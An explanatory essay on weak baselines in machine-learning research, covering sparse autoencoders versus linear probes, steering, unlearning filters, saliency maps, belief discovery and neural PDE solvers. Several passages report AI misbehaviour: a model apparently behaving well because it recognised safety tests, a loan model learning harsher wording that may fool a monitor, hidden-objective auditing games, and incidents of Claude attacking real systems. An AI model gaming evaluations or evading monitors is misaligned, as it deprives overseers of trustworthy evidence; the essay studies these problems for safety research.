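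They also trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations, and it did worse on the new jailbreaks than a probe trained on the original activations. The autoencoder had therefore lost some information about harmful intent, and no choice of features could have fully recovered it.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing superficial differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as whether a text ended in a bracket. The researchers then removed these differences, which Smith and colleagues noted slightly favoured the ordinary probes, since the probes might otherwise have relied on them.

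The team announced that it would give basic autoencoder research lower priority and work on other topics, such as comparing versions of a model and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. It based the decision on several negative results, including those of Kantamneni and of Wu, and on the shortage of convincing successes. It thought the field had probably invested too much in autoencoders, but it expected to keep using them to investigate puzzling behaviour.

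### Choosing better features

The first reply was that Wu and colleagues had steered with the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in a 2025 paper that autoencoders work well for steering if researchers select the right features. They proposed an "output score" to estimate how well a feature can steer.

Anthropic researchers later found clear examples of the problem, described in *Circuits Updates* (May 2026). For example, they asked a model for the colour of grass and examined two features that both seemed to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to concern the numerical codes for colours. When they asked for the code for green, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

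They then collected ten groups of similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature could change the model's answer. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely they were to change it. On their scale, 0 is a perfect ranking and a random order averages 0.5. Researchers normally label features using the texts that activate them most strongly. Given these texts, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the words each feature directly promotes and the later features it influences improved the score to 0.355. Ten groups are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that the usual labels are a poor guide to steering.

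Jørgensen and Hansen tested a different way of choosing features, using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". They matched features to tags by how often each feature was active in posts with that tag, filtered the matches with Arad's output score, and kept the best 50. Under the AxBench scoring rule, some of these features steered about as well as LoRA fine-tuning had in the original benchmark.

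The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen copied the LoRA score from AxBench, which measured it on a different list of concepts. Prompting scored higher with their new labels, possibly because the labels were simpler, and LoRA might have improved too if they had rerun it. They also used more test answers per feature than Wu and colleagues to set the steering strength. By picking the 50 best matches, they showed that some features steer well, but someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may not find a feature for it.

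They titled their paper with the claim that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, but they acknowledge in the text that autoencoders still lose to prompting. They think prompting may be an unfair comparison because developers train models to follow prompts. That training explains why prompting wins, but a user who can write a prompt still has no reason to steer with an autoencoder. Arad's output score made only a modest difference. Features selected without it still steered better than randomly chosen ones, so most of the gain came from matching features to topics better.

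### Finding what nobody has labelled

Another defence is that these tests measured the wrong thing. A probe needs labelled examples, but an autoencoder might reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in a comment on the DeepMind post that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better probes. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few understandable concepts, a hypothesis that isn't really about autoencoders.

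Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, agreed that discovery was the most promising use of autoencoders. But he thought a complete and clear list of concepts should have included something as important as harmful intent, so if linear probes could find harmful intent and autoencoders could not, that still counted against autoencoders. Both points seem right. The probing results refute the most ambitious hope for autoencoders but provide little evidence about how useful they are for exploration.

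Methods for discovering what a model has learned need baselines too. In an "auditing game" from 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a team with access to the training data but no autoencoder succeeded, while a team that could only chat with the model failed. A later comparison of eight techniques found that analysing the training data and inspecting autoencoder features were the most effective. Marks acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline. He also reported that the crude method of deleting gendered words did well on a task he had previously used to show the value of autoencoders.

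Marks argued that when a baseline that does not rely on interpretability wins, researchers should not blame autoencoders alone, because interpretability as a whole is less necessary for that task than they had thought. Even though a linear probe reads the model's activations, he counted it as such a baseline if researchers use it only as a classifier and learn nothing from the direction it finds.

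Researchers have since built other discovery tools that compete with sparse autoencoders. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Like a sparse autoencoder, the method needs no labelled concepts, but its output is ordinary text. AI agents that used it did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and they could succeed without seeing its training data. This is a fairer test of discovery than a comparison of probes because it covers cases where searching the data is impossible.

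A simpler alternative is to skip the second network and study the neurons directly. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that researchers had mostly misread the evidence for tangled neurons. In his preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) had one main job, and only 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. He presented this as a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one job. In November, The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work. If Cammarata is right, autoencoder researchers dismissed plain neurons as a baseline too early.

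### What leading teams work on now

The DeepMind team went further in December 2025, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working directly on safety problems and measuring its progress on them. Engels, who had co-led the probing study, was a co-author.

Nanda's talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, began with an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in some safety tests, possibly because it recognised them as tests. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind proposal, reports that subtracting a direction for this awareness from the activations raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0 to 8 percent. This steering was useful even though prompting usually works better, because telling the model that it is not being tested might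 make it suspicious. The review also warns that the proposal does not explain how researchers would notice if progress on a test task stopped reflecting progress on safety.

Simple probes have also attracted interest as monitors. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the probes detected harmful intent and suggested using them for low-compute monitoring of leading models. Shallow Review's *Monitoring concepts* lists a 2025 project by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues that reuses a model's own activations to reduce the compute that safety classifiers need. Cunningham was the lead author of one of the 2023 papers that popularised sparse autoencoders.

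Anthropic's interpretability team later changed its priorities, as Lindsey (2026) explained on December 3 in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into understandable parts, but it now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that new models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning reveals less. The team therefore wants to monitor activations directly, and linear probes are the simplest way to do this. It also investigates why models misbehave, as in recent incidents where Claude attacked real computer systems.

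Lindsey did not mention losses to simple baselines among his reasons, so the shift is not clear evidence that Anthropic accepted the 2025 results. Anthropic was still developing sparse autoencoders in June 2026 and described them as a valuable tool. By October, it was also improving the J-lens, which reads a model's concepts from its activations with a single linear calculation at each layer.

### Compared with the statisticians

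Interpretability researchers responded much faster than statisticians had. Anthropic published its first major paper on sparse autoencoders in October 2023, and DeepMind's team gave the method lower priority 17 months later, within three months of AxBench. Statisticians and forecasters took about twenty years after the first M-competition to develop a full theory of exponential smoothing, and many theorists ignored the competitions. The comparison somewhat favors the newer field, because DeepMind only had to move its own staff to other projects, while the statisticians would have had to revise an established theory.

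Interpretability differed more clearly from forecasting in its candour about negative results. A leading statistics journal had rejected Makridakis's first findings. Kantamneni and his colleagues released their paper and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, in the same year. Its senior author, Nanda, had helped to build the autoencoders that the simple baselines beat. A moderator at the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss AI safety, featured the DeepMind post partly because it reported negative results and explained how they had changed the team's plans.

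This openness had limits. Smith and colleagues published their results as an informal post because they did not think the material suited a paper, so researchers who read only journals and conference proceedings could miss it. Defenders of autoencoders, like defenders of the Box-Jenkins method, said the critics had used the tool badly, but also reran the benchmark with better features and reported that prompting still did better.

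## Where else did AI safety research miss strong baselines?

Researchers who tested sparse autoencoders could check their results because they knew which requests were harmful. Many questions in AI safety can't be checked this way, because nobody can look up why a network made a decision or what it believes. Five other cases range from one with a clear score to some with none. In adversarial training and in comparing two versions of a model, a simple baseline did the same job as the complex methods. In removing knowledge from language models, the baseline solved an easier problem. In explaining image classifiers and finding a model's beliefs, the baselines did not solve the problem, but they showed that some complex methods had not solved it either.

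### Stopping adversarial training early

An attacker can often fool an image classifier by changing the pixels so little that a person wouldn't notice. The standard defence is adversarial training. For each training image, the program looks for the small change that raises the network's error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image. It therefore tries to minimise

average over the training images of (the largest error that any allowed change can cause)

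On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, researchers usually let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. A typical attack takes ten steps. Each step moves every value 2 levels in the direction that raises the error, then pulls back any value past the limit. The robust error is the share of test images that the network gets wrong under attack.

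By 2019 researchers had proposed many refinements to adversarial training. The best known, TRADES, balances the errors on clean and attacked images, and its paper reported a robust error of 43.4 percent. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated plain adversarial training and tracked the robust error throughout. The robust error fell to 43.2 percent about halfway through, then rose to 51.4 percent by the end, although the error on the training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. Ordinary image classifiers rarely behave this way, so researchers were used to training for as long as possible.

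Most of the apparent advantage of TRADES came from stopping training early. Its reported result used a copy of the network saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6 percent. When they stopped plain adversarial training early, using the same network design and attack as the TRADES paper, its robust error was 42.3 percent.

Rice and colleagues had chosen the stopping point using the test images, as the TRADES researchers had. To see whether this mattered, they trained a smaller network and chose its stopping point using 1,000 images held out of the training set. Its robust error was 46.9 percent, compared with 46.7 percent at the stopping point that was best on the test images. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights or blanking out parts of the training images, did no better than early stopping.

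Adding 500,000 images labelled by another classifier did help, reducing the smaller network's robust error to 40.2 percent when combined with early stopping. That figure probably understates the error slightly, because it is the lowest test error reached during training, and the test error fluctuated a lot.

Extra data has been the main way to beat the baseline since then. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) describes early stopping as the default and trains on 20 million images from an image generator. With that much data, the network was best at the end of training, so stopping early hardly mattered. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with network size and the amount of data but levels off near 90 percent accuracy, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people.

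Early stopping has been harder for new training methods to beat. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents a method that avoids robust overfitting. This method clearly beats older ones at the end of training but only equals them when they stop early. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) found that Muon, a newer way of updating the weights, learned faster but still overfitted, and it recommends early stopping based on validation data. Early stopping was easy to accept because researchers could judge it by the score they already used.

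### Comparing two versions of a model

A company that updates a language model needs to know how the model's behaviour has changed, including in ways nobody thought to test. Finding such changes is called model diffing. One method feeds both versions' answers to a third model fitted with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are active more often on one version's answers than on the other's.

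*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compared this with a baseline that needs no autoencoder. A language model reads both versions' answers to each prompt and lists the differences. A program groups similar differences, and the language model summarizes each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables". Both methods worked from answers to 1,000 real user prompts.

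Kempf and colleagues then tested the hypotheses on 500 other prompts. For each pair of answers, a language model judged whether the behaviour was stronger in the version the hypothesis named, stronger in the other version, or absent from both.

- frequency = prompts where the behaviour appeared ÷ all prompts
- accuracy = prompts where the hypothesis named the right version ÷ prompts where the behaviour appeared

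One test used a model trained to give risky financial advice. The hypothesis that it gave harmful advice had a frequency of 3.4 percent, meaning the behaviour appeared on 17 of the 500 prompts, and an accuracy of 100 percent, meaning the hypothesis was right on all 17.

The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency in all three tests. The baseline's descriptions were more general. For example, when a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began using more tables, the baseline reported more tables, while the autoencoder method reported more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters used to draw them. Only the baseline reported that the model trained on financial advice gave shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The autoencoder method was better at detecting small details, such as an increase in mathematical notation.

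Neither method passed the third test, which used a model that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. Both methods read only the model's answers, and the model never expressed this assumption in its answers to the 1,000 prompts. Kempf and colleagues thought that access to the model's internal activations might have revealed it.

The study therefore does not cover tools that read the activations of both models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes one such tool, the crosscoder, which learns a single set of features shared by two models. Most published work on crosscoders compares a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. The baseline matched an interpretability method that used the same evidence, but it is still unknown whether it can match one that uses more.

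### Filters instead of forgetting

Developers sometimes want to remove information from a language model, such as a person's private data or how to make a weapon. Retraining the model from scratch without the unwanted data would be very expensive, so researchers developed unlearning methods, most of which fine-tune the existing model.

*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) used three standard benchmarks to test two approaches that need much less computation. One was a prompt that told the model to act as if it knew nothing about the subject. The other was a filter that blocked or changed certain questions or answers.

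The first benchmark is about the *Harry Potter* books. The prompt halved the model's familiarity score, but 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. The prompt also damaged unrelated abilities, cutting accuracy on a common-sense test from 58 to 19 percent, while fine-tuning cut it only to 56 percent.

The second, TOFU, requires a model to forget facts about 2, 10 or 20 invented authors. The prompt had no effect, but a simple keyword search for the authors' names blocked 100, 94 and 92 percent of the questions about them, respectively, and let the model answer every other question correctly. The search worked because nearly every question contains exactly one author's name, which made TOFU too easy a test of forgetting. One of TOFU's measures also divided by the probability of a correct answer, which is zero when a filter blocks the answer.

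The third, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions on dangerous knowledge. The filter was a small language model that checked whether a question about biology or computer science would suit an ordinary college exam. If not, the main model was told to give a random wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. A good unlearning method scores low in the first three columns and high in the last.

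| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| RMU (changes the weights) | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 |
| SSD (changes the weights) | 50.2 | 35.0 | 33.8 | 40.7 |
| Prompt | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 46.1 |
| Filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 56.6 |

The filter suppressed about as much as SSD and kept far more general knowledge. But RMU suppressed much more in biology and cybersecurity, so Thaker and colleagues' description of guardrails as "comparable" to fine-tuning is generous on this benchmark. RMU also lowered the model's score on harmless virology questions from 52 to 26 percent, while the model with the filter scored 48 percent.

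A filter leaves the knowledge in the model's weights, so if the developer publishes them, anyone can run the model without the filter or the prompt. Thaker and colleagues limited their comparison to users who reach the model through a company's service and don't try to trick it. For those users, hiding an answer has much the same effect as removing the knowledge. Only a method that changes the weights could work for a model with public weights, so the comparison tested the filter on an easier problem.

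Thaker and colleagues replied that fine-tuning may also fail at the harder job of removing knowledge from the weights. Other researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge from fine-tuned models, and a developer who has already published the original weights can't take them back. But neither point makes a filter useful once the weights are public. The benchmarks partly caused the confusion because they scored only the model's answers, so they could not show whether a method had removed knowledge from the weights. Thaker and colleagues called for measures that examine the weights directly.

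Some later work has adopted the 2024 study's baselines. *ICCU* (2026) proposes a method for handling a growing list of things to forget and compares it with a language-model filter and a trained classifier from that study.

### Saliency maps and an edge detector

A saliency map is meant to highlight the parts of an image that drove a classifier's decision. The most basic kind, the gradient map, shows how much the score for a class, such as a bird species, would change if each pixel changed slightly. These maps tend to look noisy, so researchers developed methods that produce clearer pictures. One of them, Guided Backprop, computes the gradient but discards negative values as it works backwards through the network. Researchers often judged the maps by whether they looked sensible.

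In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in an image without using a classifier. Guided Backprop's maps looked very similar to the edge detector's output. They then replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down. This erases what the network has learned, so a map that shows that learning should change a lot. Gradient maps changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which highlights broad regions. Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed, even when all the weights were random.

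Some verdicts depended on how researchers measured similarity. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and gives each pixel a positive or negative score. Its maps still looked similar after randomisation when researchers ignored the signs, but the similarity vanished almost at once when they kept them. Sundararajan and Taly had raised concerns in *A Note about* (2018), a reply to an earlier version of the study, and the final version reports results both with and without signs.

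Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, made a broader objection. One of the similarity measures includes a factor that is roughly

2 × covariance of the two maps ÷ (variance of the first + variance of the second)

If both maps have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5, this factor is 0.5. If both maps are pure noise, their covariance is zero and so is the factor. Low similarity counts as a pass, so a method that produces random noise gets the best possible score. Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising only the upper layers leaves strong signals from the lower layers, so even a faithful map should keep some of its structure.

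They then used a different test, which blurs the patches that a map marks as important and measures how much the classifier's confidence falls. Guided Backprop beat the gradient map and Integrated Gradients, and LRP, which several of the researchers had helped to invent, also did well. Both tests have a sensible rationale, but they rank the methods differently. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images built so that the researchers knew which object determined the label, and Guided Backprop passed the randomisation test on those images. The paper also points out that in general nobody knows what the correct saliency map is.

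*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) used another task with a known answer. The researchers made three training sets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a faint watermark. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. The AUC of networks trained on the first set fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was unrelated to the animal, which shows that they had learned to rely on it.

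A good map should therefore emphasise the watermark more for these networks than for the others. All five popular methods that Clark and colleagues tested emphasised it for every network, including those that had never seen a watermark in training. Whether a test image had a watermark explained more than 45 percent of the variation in how much importance the maps gave to that area, while whether the network had learned to use the watermark explained at most 3 percent. The maps again resembled the output of an edge filter.

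The edge detector served as a control because it uses no information about the network. It can't explain a classifier, so it didn't beat the complex methods the way early stopping did. Researchers now use the randomisation test with more caution. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still runs it but leaves out the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticised, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the test necessary but not sufficient.

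### Finding what a model believes

A language model may repeat a common misconception even if its activations contain information that the claim is false. Labels from people don't fully solve this problem, because people may share the misconception. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for the model's beliefs without labels. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?", adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other, and trains a probe to give each version a probability of being true. The probe minimises

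(p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + (the smaller of p(yes) and p(no))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Burns and colleagues hoped that few things in a model other than its knowledge would be both consistent and confident in this way.

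Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve zero loss under Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) by detecting any yes-or-no property of the questions, whatever the true answers are. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when a question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question. The proof doesn't establish that training will find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

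They asked a language model whether film reviews were positive, and randomly added the word "Banana" to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS then did no better than guessing at whether a review was positive. Many of its 50 training runs, which differed only in their random starting weights, had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed". In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and CCS learned to predict her opinion.

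They also compared CCS with two standard methods that ignore its consistency rule. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations vary most, and k-means sorts those differences into two groups. Both behaved much like CCS, and all three tended to find whatever feature was most prominent. Scott Emmons had already pointed out that PCA was about 97 or 98 percent as effective as CCS in the original paper's results. Most of CCS's performance came from the pairs of prompts, and its special loss function added little.

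Researchers have since tried to repair or replace CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and adjusts each group separately to remove distracting features. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. In a test designed to make it fail, this method could not discover that the better poem was the one that mentioned the sun, because the model had no reason to connect the sun with quality. A later method that repeatedly prompts a model with its own previous answers had similar accuracy and used much less compute.

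*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of unsupervised elicitation methods and found none that was reliable. On mathematics problems, adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, nearly all the methods predicted the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

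Another test was to spot malicious computer commands after training on examples that were all or nearly all safe. The only method with an AUC above 0.75 was a simple probe trained with a few labels on an easy task, comparing numbers. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one, so such a probe can beat methods that use no labels, but not reliably.

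### When nobody can observe the target

Showing that a baseline beats a complex method requires a score, and most scores require known correct answers. Forecasters can get those answers by waiting for next month's sales, but researchers who want to know what a model believes, or whether it meant to deceive, may never get them.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers can't yet test detectors of strategic deception properly, because they lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Strategic deception means deliberately trying to create a false belief, which can be hard to tell from behavior. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden, for instance, may be tricking its owner, or may have learned that whining opens the door.

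The same doubt arises with a model trained to assess loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities in harsher language. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit. Nobody knows which, so nobody can judge whether a detector is right to flag it. An obvious simple baseline is to ask the model follow-up questions such as "did you just lie?", but without reliable labels researchers can't tell whether a probe is better.

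They considered several ways around the problem and expected each to help but not solve it. Researchers could look for statements that a model believes to be false, but that requires knowing the model's beliefs, which CCS failed to find. They could also take labels from the model's written reasoning. That method is sound for current models but may not be for future ones.

Another approach is to test a method on something where there is nothing to find. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis still found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers need a similar control and proposes using networks with random weights. In its example, a probe on an untrained language model could predict to some extent whether sentences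 from film reviews were positive. A probe on a trained model therefore has to be more accurate than one on an untrained model before its accuracy is evidence of what the model learned.

The paper calls beating a random network a low bar. Several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well, and passing that test doesn't show which of them is correct.

Researchers can also plant the answer, as Clark and colleagues did with the watermark, and then test whether a simple baseline wins. The result carries over only if real cases resemble the planted one. That resemblance is especially doubtful for deception, because a model trained to misbehave when it sees a trigger phrase may be reacting by reflex. Canavan and colleagues add that when nobody can check a method's answers in use, its failures may go unnoticed until they cause serious harm. They warn that even a method that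 passes their own tests could fail on real tasks.

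## Why are weak baselines common and corrections slow?

Researchers who solve physics equations or classify linked data frequently test new methods against weak baselines, even though they have reliable answers to score against, unlike researchers who look for deception in language models. A baseline is weak when it understates what established methods can do, either because the researchers ran a good method badly or because they chose a poor one.

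### How often baselines are weak

A partial differential equation describes how a quantity, such as the speed of air around a wing, changes over space and time. Standard solvers divide space into a grid and move forward in small time steps. A finer grid makes the solution more accurate but slower to compute. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce approximate solutions faster.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every article that used machine learning to solve an equation related to fluids and compared its speed with a standard solver. They went through the publications of 258 researchers and everything that cited two key papers, and found 82 such articles. In 76 of them, the researchers claimed to beat the standard solver. McGreivy and Hakim then checked each article's main claim against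 two rules:

- Equal accuracy: compare the speed of the two methods at the same accuracy, or their accuracy at the same running time.
- Efficient solver: use a standard solver that is fast for that particular equation.

Sixty of the 76 articles (79 percent) broke at least one rule. Two more were doubtful, and 14 passed.

The equal accuracy rule matters because a standard solver can also run faster at lower accuracy. In two dimensions, a grid with a tenth as many points in each direction has a hundredth as many cells, and the solver can usually take time steps ten times as long, so it does about a thousandth of the work. A researcher who compares a less accurate neural network with the fine-grid solver that produced its training data could therefore report a thousandfold speedup that the solver could match on a coarser grid.

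Lack of expertise can't explain most of the weak baselines that McGreivy and Hakim found. Of the 60 articles with weak baselines, they list 25 that broke the rule of comparing against an efficient solver, so the other 35 broke only the rule of comparing at equal accuracy. Choosing the best solver for an equation takes expertise that many machine learning researchers lack, but anyone who has a standard solver can rerun it on a coarser grid to match the accuracy of the machine learning model.

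McGreivy and Hakim graded the articles by their own judgement, although they passed an article when they were unsure. They also reran ten of the results with stronger baselines, and the baseline beat the neural network in seven. The most cited of the 76 articles had reported a solver up to 1,000 times faster than the standard one, but in the rerun it was 7 times faster. Another network had been reported as 80 times faster and was slightly slower in the rerun. They mostly chose highly cited articles on simple problems for these reruns, so the ten are not a random sample.

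*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) counted weak baselines in graph learning, which predicts the properties of linked items, such as the topic of a research paper from the papers it cites. Ritzert used a language model to extract 27,723 results from the tables of 885 peer-reviewed papers, then checked whether another paper had already published a significantly better score for the same method on the same data. This was true of at least one result in 67.1 percent of the papers.

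"Significantly" is meant in the statistical sense here, so the difference in scores may be small. Ritzert used a standard test at the 5 percent level when both papers reported how much their runs varied, and counted any difference as significant when neither did.

Chance probably produced part of the 67.1 percent. The papers contributed about 31 results each on average. If each result had one earlier score to compare with, and the two differed only by luck, the earlier score would be significantly better 2.5 percent of the time, and about 54 percent of papers would have at least one such result. The real contribution of chance is hard to estimate. It is reduced by new methods, which have no earlier scores, and by authors often copying old scores instead of rerunning a baseline, but increased by well-known baselines, which have many earlier scores.

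Ritzert's other figures are therefore more informative. On one data set, 29.6 percent of individual results had a significantly better score elsewhere, far more than 2.5 percent. He also measured how much of the gap between the reported baseline and the best method the better score closed. If a paper reports 70 for a baseline, an earlier paper reports 76 and the best method scores 80, the earlier score closes 60 percent of the gap. In 38.5 percent of cases, the better score closed at least half. Some of these scores may come from incompatible test set-ups, which Ritzert's program can't always detect.

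Ritzert also looked at a simple baseline, a plain neural network that ignores the links between items. On Cornell, a small data set of university web pages, this network's best published score beat every graph method in 57.3 percent of the papers. But he used the best score published at any date, so some of the researchers could not have known about it.

Older counts suggest that the problem is not specific to machine learning. According to Armstrong, only 22 percent of the empirical papers in *Management Science* from 1955 to 1976 tested several competing hypotheses. In five marketing journals from 1984 to 1999, fewer than 15 percent tested reasonable alternatives. One pair of researchers fitted their own forecasting model to 28 observations and its competitor to two. *How Low Can You Go?* (Ganguly and Menzies, 2025) cites a survey of 229 software engineering papers on language models, in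 which 5 percent of the papers made a comparison with a simpler approach.

### How unequal tuning creates a lead

Suppose two methods are equally good. Each one's score depends on its settings, and across reasonable settings the scores vary around the same average with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The researchers try 50 settings for the new method and report the best, but they run the baseline only once. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 50 is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The new method should therefore lead by

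2.25 × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 points

although it is no better than the baseline. The table shows how this lead depends on the number of settings.

| Settings tried for the new method | Expected lead over a baseline run once (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 1.12 |
| 200 | 1.37 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few trials. If the researchers tried ten settings for the baseline too, the new method's expected lead would fall from 1.12 to 0.35 points.

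Whether the 1.1 points are real depends on why the scores vary. Some settings are better than others, and a user who adopts the best one will keep the gain. But scores also vary with the random starting weights and the particular test examples, and the gain from picking a lucky run disappears on new data.

The winning setting's lead usually comes from both real differences between settings and luck. Suppose real differences have a standard deviation of 0.4 points and luck has one of 0.3. Their combined standard deviation is 0.5, because variances add (0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25). Real differences account for 64 percent of the variance, so on average 64 percent of the winner's lead is real. About 0.72 points of its 1.12-point lead will remain on new data, and 0.40 will disappear. If the researchers choose the setting on validation data and report its score on separate test data, they will report only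 the 0.72-point lead.

The 0.72-point gain still doesn't show which method is better, since the baseline would gain as much from the same search. Separate test data therefore protect against luck but not against unequal tuning. In a fair comparison, both methods get the same search. If the new method then gains more because its performance depends more on its settings, that is a legitimate advantage, provided the gain holds on new data.

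This calculation assumes the baseline's single setting is average. Default settings may be better than average, since developers choose them with some care, or much worse if the developers had different data in mind.

Luck also affects Ritzert's count, because he compared each result with the best score published so far. When fifty groups have run the same baseline, the highest score is partly due to luck, so a group that ran the baseline carefully and reported a typical score can seem to have run it badly.

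Researchers who propose a method usually also choose and run the baselines it is compared with. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes a study of seven papers that reported better reasoning in language models after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The scores these papers gave for the models before this training were well below those that others had already published.

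### Novelty, authors' stakes and the low reward for checking

McGreivy and Hakim doubt that many researchers set out to mislead. They think well-meaning people look for ways machine learning could be useful and are less interested in reporting where it isn't. Researchers make many choices while writing an article, such as which equations to test and which results to put in the abstract, and each choice can slightly favor a positive result. Researchers also have a career incentive to report positive results, because academic posts and well-paid industry jobs in the field depend on the belief that machine learning will be useful to science.

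To observe the pressure toward selective reporting, McGreivy and Hakim took a random sample of 60 articles that used physics-informed neural networks, a popular kind of solver known to be much slower than standard methods. They compared these with the 76 articles whose researchers claimed to be faster than standard solvers. In the group claiming to be faster, 80 percent of the abstracts reported the comparison with standard solvers. In the physics-informed sample, 8 percent of the abstracts did, and only 12 percent of the articles mentioned it anywhere. The two groups may differ in other ways, since some people use physics-informed networks for purposes other than speed, but the gap is so large that selective reporting probably explains much of it.

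Armstrong gives examples from other fields. Medical researchers find drugs more effective when they have a financial interest in them. In 29 Israeli political surveys, more independent pollsters made more accurate predictions.

The evidence on reviewers is weaker. McGreivy and Hakim argue that articles with weak baselines are more likely to get into prestigious venues because machine learning rewards new ideas and positive results, but they did not measure acceptance rates. *Scientific novelty beyond the experiment* describes how reviewers may also resist results that conflict with the prevailing view, and adds that this conservatism also prevents errors. A reviewer may therefore welcome a new method that extends what the field already does but distrust evidence that such extensions add nothing. Both tendencies worked against Makridakis's 1979 paper, which offered no new method and contradicted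 what its reviewers believed.

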